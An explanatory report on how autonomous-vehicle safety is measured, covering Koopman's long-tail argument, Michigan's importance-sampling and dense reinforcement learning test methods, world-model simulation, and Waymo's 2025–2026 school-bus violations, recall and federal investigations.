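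But a long list of rare bugs may account for little of the risk. If a program has 600 bugs that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years and one bug that causes a failure every five years, the 600 together cause 0.12 failures a year and the single bug causes 0.2, so fixing that one helps more than fixing all the others. Zhao and colleagues use Adams's result to warn testers that finding more bugs may do little for safety if the bugs are of the rarest kind. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, which is an advantage over searching for exotic scenarios. For Koopman's ceiling to matter, the rare types must be numerous and together account for much of the risk, but Adams's percentage shows only that they can be numerous.

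*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent evidence about driving, though it does not settle the matter. The researchers analysed recorded movements of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and measured how far the actual acceleration differed from the prediction. Many traffic simulators assume that these differences follow a bell curve. On average, differences of more than five standard deviations were about 70,000 times as frequent as a bell curve predicts. A modified power law predicted their frequency to within about 12% on average.

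Simulated human drivers whose departures followed the bell curve had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while those whose departures followed the power law had about 3.1 crashes per million miles. The real rate is about 2 per million miles, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The study is good evidence that sudden, extreme movements are far more common than the usual models imply, and that simulators should allow for them.

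Chen, Huang and colleagues did not measure the tail in Koopman's argument, though. They studied the size of one quantity, whereas the missing mass depends on how many types of situation there are and how often each occurs. A driver who brakes hard for a familiar red light produces an extreme departure, but the situation is not new. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus may produce no departure, even if the situation is new to it. The fitted exponents also differed widely between data sets, and there is no way to convert them into a value of b.

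A company with a good log could measure the tail by making the Good-Turing estimate twice. Suppose the first estimate, after 2,000 surprises, is 15%. If the tail follows a power law, the second estimate, after 20,000 surprises, should be about 9.5% with b = 1.25 or about 4.7% with b = 2. If there were instead 1,000 equally likely types, the first estimate would be similar, about 14%, but the second would be practically zero. The company would have to use the same categories and drive in the same places for both estimates. The result would show whether further driving was still worthwhile.

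### Handling situations the car has never met

The formula for M(n) describes a car that fails in every new type of situation. Real cars can handle some new types, which is the most important objection to reading the missing mass as a measure of danger. Hutter's list of the extensions his simple model would need includes learners that can generalise.

A repair can cover far more than the case that prompted it. Training a car to recognise people in yellow raincoats may also help with yellow vests and yellow umbrellas. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a model of learning in which every example is built from hidden rules. The learner can infer the rules without seeing every combination. Its errors decline slowly at first, then steeply once it has enough examples. If driving situations are combinations of a manageable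 number of parts, progress might be much faster than under the power-law formula. However, that model uses artificial data, and Koopman's example of the person holding a stop sign shows that a combination can call for behaviour that is not apparent from its parts.

If a car could generalise well enough to handle nine out of ten new situations correctly the first time it met them, the share it got wrong would immediately fall by a factor of ten. At b = 1.25, achieving the same improvement through repairs alone would take 100,000 times as much driving.

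A repair can also cover only part of a type. The formula counts a type as dealt with once it has been seen, but one example may not be enough to train a system. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose counting the total probability of all types seen fewer than a chosen number of times. They tried this on recordings of human movement from wearable sensors. When they divided the activities finely by sensor tilt and movement intensity, about 95% of the probability lay in types seen fewer than five times. This figure does not apply to roads, and it depends heavily on the fine division, but it shows how much larger the poorly covered share can be than the wholly unseen one.

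Many surprises are also harmless. A car may safely pass a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement even if it has never met one before. Koopman's example counts only unsafe surprises, so it already excludes such cases. To include differences in harm, Pal and colleagues multiply each type's probability by a weight for its consequences. Risk falls faster than the missing mass if the worst harm comes from common situations, such as other drivers running red lights, and more slowly if the rarest types are also the most severe.

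Waymo's low rate of injury crashes limits how many injuries the tail can be causing now, because crashes in new types of situation are included in that rate. A large missing mass is tolerable if unusual situations seldom hurt anyone. Koopman's argument is about how hard it is to lower the rate of unsafe surprises further. It does not show whether the rate is already low enough.

The remaining possibility is a cautious default, such as slowing down whenever something looks wrong. In the NASA talk, Koopman described a design with a "doer" and a "checker". The doer is the complicated software that plans the car's movements. The checker is simpler, conventionally engineered software that takes over if the doer crosses the limits of safe operation. Nobody has to list the doer's possible mistakes, because the checker responds to all of them in the same way.

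A checker still relies on perception. It can enforce a safe distance from a pedestrian only if the perception system has detected the pedestrian, and Koopman had no comparable solution for perception based on machine learning. Slowing down or stopping is not always safe either, since a car that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train. No default response helps if the car fails to detect that a situation is unusual, which is why Koopman insisted in 2018 that the car must be able to detect when it encounters something unexpected.

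### Koopman's position in 2026

Koopman returned to the subject in 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He still thinks there are too many edge cases to catch them all, but in his view that was never the goal. He says the relevant question is "can we catch enough of them" for people to accept the risk from the rest. His answer is "perhaps", though he thinks doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

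This claim is weaker than the word "ceiling" suggests, and it leaves room for the objections above. *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* identified the number of types of surprise as the obstacle. By 2026 Koopman also worried that a repair may fail even when engineers know exactly what went wrong. He points to Waymo's difficulties with school buses and speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from the camera image to the steering. Such a system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may be hard to find training data that will remove an unwanted behaviour.

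Koopman also answers two common defences of the industry. He says artificial training data from generative AI will probably help with some unusual combinations but will not be enough to fill the gaps, because it too reflects the statistics of what people have recorded. When supporters say that an incident did no harm, he answers that a dangerous event is still a safety problem even if everyone was lucky.

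Waymo's injury record is the strongest evidence against Koopman's pessimism. If injuries are the standard, the fleet has already caught enough edge cases, years ahead of his forecast. Koopman would not accept injuries as the only standard, since he asks for acceptable safety in every respect that matters to the people affected. The cars and their remote assistants also produced Waymo's result together, so it doesn't show that the software could handle rare situations alone.

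Some of the remaining work therefore happens after release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Koopman co-wrote, treats gaps in a released car's requirements as inevitable. Its definition of safety includes managing those gaps, as well as updates throughout the vehicle's life. In the 2026 essay, he urges companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story, and to prepare for foreseeable events such as earthquakes.

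Koopman's own arithmetic shows that fixing each surprise when it first appears brings only a 1% improvement in a billion miles if there are 100,000 equally rare types. Prompt repair is more useful when one fix covers a whole class of situations, or when a surprise turns out to be more common than it first appeared. After a single sighting, engineers often cannot tell whether the surprise is one of 100 types or one of 100,000.

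## The Michigan experiments that make rare events common in testing

In a simulation, testers can make dangerous situations as frequent as they like. The car will crash far more often than in real traffic, so the raw crash count is a poor guide to its safety. Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed a way to correct for this. Their method is the strongest technical response to RAND's calculation that testing could take hundreds of millions of miles.

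### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) define the curse of rarity as the rarity of safety-critical events in a high-dimensional space, which is a space that takes many variables to describe. For a few minutes of city driving, these variables include the position and speed of every nearby road user at every moment, the weather and the road layout. Dangerous combinations of these variables are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them.

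The shortage makes crash rates slow to measure, and it also hampers learning. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's settings, and applies the average change. Uneventful examples add noise to this average but hardly any useful information. If ρ is the share of examples that are safety-critical, Liu and Feng proved that:

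variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the program needs about a million times as many examples to make an equally reliable step. The proof assumes that the changes suggested by uneventful examples average to zero, and that a single uneventful example suggests a change of similar size to a single critical one. Liu and Feng think the second assumption holds best early in training, so the curse hinders learning from the start. The curse also gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

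Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential to this difficulty, which people in the industry often call the long tail. If the only danger on the road were drivers running red lights, and a car met one every ten million miles, engineers would have just one type of failure to fix, so Koopman's argument would not apply. The driving data would still contain almost nothing to learn from. Koopman is concerned with how many types of surprise there are, while the curse of rarity is about how seldom any dangerous event occurs. A method that overcomes the curse may therefore leave Koopman's problem unsolved.

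### Importance sampling

The Michigan method builds on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Liu and Feng (2022) give the example of a spacecraft computer that almost never fails, in an earlier version titled *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. An engineer would have to simulate a huge number of missions to see one failure, so the engineer instead makes failures more likely in the simulation and then corrects the result for that change.

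Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in one of every ten such cut-ins and at no other time. Its true crash rate is then one per million trips, so ordinary testing would take about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

The tester instead changes the simulated traffic so that a cut-in happens on half of all trips. In 1,000 trips there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, a raw crash rate of 5%. Each crash then gets a weight, which is the probability of the cut-in in real traffic divided by its probability in the test:

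0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

The 50 crashes have a total weight of 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 trips gives 0.000001, or one crash per million trips, which is the correct answer. This is about as precise as an estimate from 50 million ordinary trips, because both are based on about 50 crashes.

In general, let x be everything the surrounding traffic does during a run, P(x) its probability in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate over n runs is:

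crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that end in a crash

This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q(x) is above zero for every x that could both happen in real traffic and lead to a crash.

Long trips make the weights hard to control. A run's weight is the product of one ratio for each move whose probability the tester has changed. Ten vehicles that each choose a move ten times a second make 1,000 moves in ten seconds. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand of 0.99 to about 0.00004. A few runs with very large weights would then dominate the estimate. The Michigan researchers avoid this by letting almost all the traffic behave naturally, which keeps nearly every ratio at 1. They change the behaviour of one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when it could cause a crash.

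### Dense reinforcement learning

The remaining problem is to decide how often that vehicle should do something dangerous at each such moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward.

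Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because of the curse of rarity. At most moments, nothing the other vehicles do affects whether the car is about to crash, so those moments only add noise. Dense reinforcement learning discards them and joins the remaining moments as if they were consecutive. The researchers chose which moments to keep using a rough estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second.

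The researchers first compared the two versions on the simpler task of making the eight nearest vehicles cause as many crashes as possible. The dense version discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. It learned to cause crashes, in one case by having three vehicles box the car in, while the ordinary version made no progress.

To estimate the crash rate well, a tester needs to cover the crashes most likely in real traffic, not just cause as many crashes as possible. For the actual test, Feng and colleagues therefore penalised the network whenever a crash had a large weight, which means that the crash is too rare in the test compared with real traffic. The network then learns to cause such crashes more often.

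A network that gathers training data by acting on what it has learned so far may never encounter the crashes it has learned to avoid. It can even learn to act in ways that keep hard-to-measure crashes from appearing. When the researchers trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data under a fixed rule that gave the chosen vehicle a 1% chance of making a dangerous move.

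### What the 2023 study found

The most detailed check used a simulated self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. Natural traffic produced 1.58 crashes per ten million runs, while the trained traffic produced 3.21 per thousand runs, a rate about 20,000 times as high. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary testing within the precision of the experiment. The distributions of impact speeds and near misses also agreed.

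The ordinary tests limited that precision. Even 234 million runs in natural traffic would have contained only about 37 crashes, too few for the comparison to reveal a small bias. It does rule out a large one, which is a good result for a method that changes the crash rate by a factor of 20,000.

The table shows how many tests it took to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

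| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

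The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source ADS. It drove on two test tracks in Michigan where all the other vehicles were virtual. A computer simulated them and sent their positions to the car by radio, so the car could brake or swerve in response without risking a physical collision with them.

The much larger speed-ups on the tracks are not directly comparable with those in simulation, because Feng and colleagues used a simplified model of human driving for the track tests. The full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times in simulation is the more useful figure.

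### The 2026 safety assessment

Three years later the group proposed a full test that an outside body could run on any ADS without knowing how its software works. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the statistical test with a set of basic driving tasks, similar to a driving licence exam. They cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testing only unusual cases would miss many of the situations that lead to crashes.

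The statistical test needs simulated drivers who make mistakes as often as real ones, but recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how often real drivers make them. Liu and colleagues therefore added the mistakes themselves. At any moment, a simulated driver may fail to notice one of the six nearest road users for a while. They then adjusted how often each kind of error occurred until the mix of crashes resembled the mix in official statistics.

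*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, so this agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

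The car under test again ran Autoware. It passed 6 of the 14 basic tasks, and a single collision in any test case meant failing the task. It obeyed traffic lights every time but hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk. In the statistical test, its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so this figure should not be applied to robotaxis.

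Ordinary simulation would also have revealed a crash rate that high fairly quickly. The 2023 simulations are better evidence that the method works for a safe car, because the simulated car crashed only about once every 1.6 million miles. But its driving software was a simple model, and neither study tested a commercial robotaxi.

The 2026 test also revealed failures that nobody had listed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze after replanning its path around a vehicle that had edged into its lane. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction software, which did not account for traffic lights, predicted that a vehicle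 facing a red light would keep going. The developers had already documented this limitation.

Some failures will be harder to find this way. The simulator chooses which manoeuvres to make more frequent by estimating how likely each one is to cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. A situation that people find easy but the car's software handles badly is therefore made little or no more frequent.

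### Generated video worlds

Both Michigan studies gave Autoware the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles, so the tests could not catch perception errors, such as the failure to detect people in yellow clothing. Liu and colleagues name sensor realism and the realism of human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulation and the road. They suggest that world models could help. These programs, trained largely on video, generate what the car's sensors would show next as the car moves.

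*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, February 2026) describes such a system, which generates both camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). Engineers can ask for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road, even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one. The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out.

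Other developers have published some validation results. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, recreates real drives in its simulator, matching the weather, the light and the behaviour of other road users. It then compares the vehicle's path in the simulation with its path on the road. In March 2025 Waabi announced that its simulator had a realism score of 99.7%. Comparing paths is sensible because small visual flaws don't matter if the vehicle drives the same way.

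*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar check on a generated video world. When the researchers gave a planning program the generated version of recorded images, its planned position four seconds ahead changed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99.0% of frames. These results are encouraging for ordinary driving, but a high average can hide errors in the rare frames where a wrong decision causes a crash. The other road users also followed their recorded paths, so they could not react if the car did something new.

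In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving world models and found that the one with better video quality was worse at following the car's commanded actions. If the car brakes and the generated world doesn't respond, the test result is worthless. World models learn mostly from recordings of human driving, so they are least reliable when the tested car does something that people rarely do.

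Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, starting with video quality. At the highest level, a developer must show that good results in the simulation predict good results on the road, within a stated range of conditions. The level below requires a method for telling whether the simulator or the car caused a failure. Oefinger and colleagues would calibrate that method against records of real failures, which are scarce and which a developer can gather only by watching cars on the road.

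A generated scene with an elephant, however realistic, can show only whether the car would stop. Calculating how much such encounters add to the crash rate also requires weighting the result by the probability of meeting an elephant, which the video does not supply.

### Situations missing from the traffic model

The same requirement limits the Michigan method. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. It agrees with results on real roads only if the traffic model matches real traffic.

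In the invented example, suppose the model's rate for dangerous cut-ins is one in 200,000 trips instead of one in 100,000. Every weight is then half what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more tests would reduce the estimate's margin of error but would not correct this bias.

Leaving a situation out of the model is worse. Suppose that on one real trip in a million, a road worker waves the car into the oncoming lane and the car always crashes. This raises the true crash rate from one to two per million trips. If the model contains no road workers, the simulation never produces these crashes, and the estimate stays at one per million however many trips the tester runs. Weighting can't correct the estimate, because it only changes how much each simulated crash counts.

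The 2023 model covered moving vehicles and road geometry. Weather, temporary changes to the road and several other kinds of condition were left for later work, so the test did not include roadworks.

A traffic model covers more than the recordings used to build it. Simulated drivers choose their moves one at a time, so they can produce combinations of familiar elements that no one has filmed, as the roundabout fault shows. But the model cannot produce elements it lacks, such as a stop sign for jet fighters or a new kind of scooter.

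### Repairing the model with field data

Supporters of simulation can reply that these gaps are temporary, because when a car meets something missing from the model, engineers can add it and then test thousands of variations. Feng and colleagues expected to extend their model this way, by collecting large amounts of driving data on conditions such as weather. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit already record the type, speed and direction of each road user for the university's simulations.

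The roadwork simulations by Ghosh and colleagues show that such repairs need not depend on a company's own fleet. Ordinary dashcam video does not show how far away things are, so the researchers matched each video to Google Street View images taken at known positions. They recovered 4,244 scenes from 4,375 videos. They checked each scene by replaying the human driver's path through it. Because the driver had got through without incident, a poor score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. About half of the scenes passed.

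This is a strong reply, and it also helps when the software changes. How often a worker waves traffic into the oncoming lane depends on the road, not on the car's software, so an estimate remains useful after an update. The developer can run each new release through the same simulated traffic in days or weeks, without waiting for it to build up a crash record on the road.

But the reply makes simulation depend on monitoring, because somebody has to notice the missing situation first. Engineers then need to know how common it is. They cannot learn that from the dashcam collection, because the researchers chose it for its roadworks.

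It also takes a long time to measure how often a rare situation occurs. If a fleet has encountered a situation once in ten million miles, the 95% range for its true frequency runs from about once in 1.8 million miles to once in 400 million. The simulation can measure precisely how the car responds, but the situation's contribution to the crash rate remains uncertain by a factor of about 220, and only more observation of real roads can narrow that range.

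## Waymo and stopped school buses

School buses were a known hazard. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and Waymo's software included features designed for school buses. Yet from August 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses, and some did so after Waymo had installed a fix. Nobody has reported an injury from these incidents.

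A stopped school bus signals to drivers with flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the bus's left side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children cross far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them.

### The Atlanta footage

In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired footage of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (MPR News, 2025). The footage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's opening summary, the *ODI Resume* (2025), the incident happened on 22 September, and the car had no safety operator on board. The car came out of a side street facing the right side of the bus and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner and turned left across its front, passing the crossing control arm near children who were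 getting off. It continued down the road along the whole left side of the bus, passing the stop arm.

NHTSA had only this one incident on file, and had learned of it from the news report, not from Waymo. The agency still thought there had very likely been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much more evidence. In 2024 it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Footage of suspected violations goes automatically to BusPatrol, the camera company, a district official said in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

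By October the cameras had filmed Waymo cars passing buses 12 times. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that on 29 October the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. The district later released video of 19 violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them to between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

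On 20 November the district wrote to Waymo again. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers put the average at 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The car then continued through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during school bus hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

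The lawyers also complained that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates did not work, because Waymo did not finish installing them on its cars until 17 November.

Human drivers break the same law in far greater numbers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the camera programme. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on illegal passes per bus encountered.

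Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo a follow-up email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She asked whether the company had stopped operating during bus hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall.

### Recall 25E084

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said that it believed its recent software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools. The formal filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles.

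In that filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a conflict between stopping for school buses and a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature was not new, but it caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo installed that release widely in mid-September.

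The August release is therefore a real example of an update that introduced a new failure into a fleet with a good injury record. Waymo caught it fairly quickly through its own monitoring. In the first event that Waymo links to the defect, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to install a fix without waiting for the next regular release. After validation, Waymo rolled it out between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event.

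Every affected car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It also argued that the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That lowers the risk but can't remove it, because a child may step out from behind the bus, where the sensors can't detect them.

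### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute.

In early December, Hafezizadeh tried to help by offering Waymo the use of a parking lot and some of the district's buses. Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the session. Wired reported in March 2026 that the district's help had not solved the problem, and Koopman cites the article to support his view that such repairs can fail.

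By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. On 19 January a robotaxi drove past an extended stop arm while children waited to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, then opened its own investigation. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't regulate vehicles. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added to its investigation a violation on 25 March, which happened while children were boarding. Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

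### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped on an undivided road in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in daylight and clear weather, was the first vehicle to stop.

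Three passenger vehicles travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

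The software had stopped the car and asked for help, as Koopman wants an ADS to do when it is unsure. The human assistant then gave the wrong answer. Koopman warns that a computer driver cannot correct some mistakes of this kind, so he calls for companies to train, qualify and monitor their assistants. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No" or determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin.

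### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. That is nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. In the query, NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

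Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places a majority of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure runs only to 14 November 2025, before the software fix was complete, and the school district had counted 24 by mid-January. If NHTSA's count includes the first 19, it must also include at least 20 later incidents, far more than the local reports describe. But the count may not include all 19, since the filing lists only eight citations from Austin.

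The fix may still have reduced how often incidents happened, even though most of them came after it. Waymo finished installing it about 13 weeks into the school year, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, there would be slightly more incidents after the fix than before it even if the fix had cut the weekly number by 60%. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, so the cars would have met more buses each week.

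Waymo answered that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not verify this claim. A recall query is an inquiry, not a finding that the remedy failed, but NHTSA can demand a new or wider recall if it concludes that the remedy fell short.

The query is separate from the agency's investigation of a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB reported that the child had minor injuries.

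### Which situations the software missed

A self-driving system can recognise every school bus and still handle some of them badly, because a bus's role in traffic changes. A moving bus is ordinary traffic, but once it stops and extends its stop sign, it also controls the traffic around it. NHTSA counts its signs and lights as traffic control devices. Koopman points out that the stop sign requires a car to stay put when extended and has no effect when folded back. Waymo's software added a third role by treating the bus as a priority vehicle that other cars should not delay. In the situation behind the recall, the bus was a familiar object, but the software determined that the car was blocking it.

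The reported incidents differ in several other ways:

| Variation | Incident | Why it may be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Approach from a side street | Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | The stop arm is on the far side of the bus |
| Long stop | Austin, 1 December 2025 | The car has to keep waiting although nothing seems to change |
| Bus on the opposite side of a wide road | Austin, 12 January 2026 | The bus is not in the car's path, and other vehicles keep moving |
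| Student already across the car's path | Austin, autumn 2025 | The lane ahead is clear, but the law still requires the car to wait |

The last column is inference, because neither Waymo nor the investigators have published an analysis of each incident. The variations suggest that recognising the bus was often easier than responding to it correctly. In several cases the car slowed or stopped correctly but did not stay stopped.

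### Why the fix fell short

The recall dealt with one cause, but the evidence suggests there were others. Austin's cameras filmed violations in the first week of classes in August, but Waymo did not install the faulty release widely until mid-September, so the earliest violations probably had a different cause. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, while the recall describes cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo may have known of further problems, since the November software also included what it called other enhancements to behaviour around school buses.

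The remote assistant's mistake is a documented cause of one violation. The car drove on after the assistant told it that the signals were not active, so no change to how the software predicts other vehicles' movements could have prevented the violation. A month earlier, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had required Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and to hand over video of any incident in which an assistant took part. The number of violations that involved an assistant is not public.

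Waymo's tests before release also missed something, since violations continued after the November fix passed the company's validation. The tests may have contained too few of the situations in which the cars fail, or too few encounters to reveal a rare failure. In January 2026 Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If the cars failed once in every thousand encounters, a test with 100 staged encounters would have about a 90% chance of showing no failure.

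It is unclear why the Austin session didn't help more. The seven buses, from different manufacturers, gave the system examples of what buses look like, but a parking lot provides few examples of traffic, side streets or children who have just crossed. If the software was misjudging what a bus was about to do, more pictures of buses would hardly have helped. A simpler possibility is that the cars that committed the next two or three violations were not yet running software that used the new data, since Waymo had needed several weeks to find the cause of the first defect and install a fix.

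Koopman's suggestion that end-to-end learning is to blame is also conjecture, and the recall report fits it only partly. Waymo named a feature and a change in prediction that together produced the behaviour, which suggests that its engineers could trace this failure to particular parts of the system. Those parts may still rely on machine learning, though, and correcting one can have effects that are hard to foresee. The NTSB's final report may show which explanation is right.

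### Checking a fix on the road

Until a fix has been on the road for a while, the claim that it works is a prediction. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, if a fix did nothing, the chance of two weeks without a violation would be about 5%, so two clean weeks would be fair evidence of some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, the district's cameras would have to record no violations for 20 school weeks.

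Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, 15 days after it finished installing the fix. Its Austin record for those days already included the violation of 1 December, and even a record with no violations would have shown only that the fix had some effect.

The later figures are more favourable to Waymo. Local reports describe about seven violations in Austin between mid-November and 25 March, or roughly one every two school weeks. That is about a third of the autumn rate, though the public count may be incomplete. At the lower rate, the cameras would on average have recorded about ten more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between 25 March and the opening of the query. If there really were none, that is unlikely to be chance, and something Waymo changed after the first fix probably worked.

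But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. Waymo's recall report describes one such event, the first that the company linked to the defect. A lack of citations is good evidence that cars are stopping for buses in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but much weaker evidence in a city where few buses have them.

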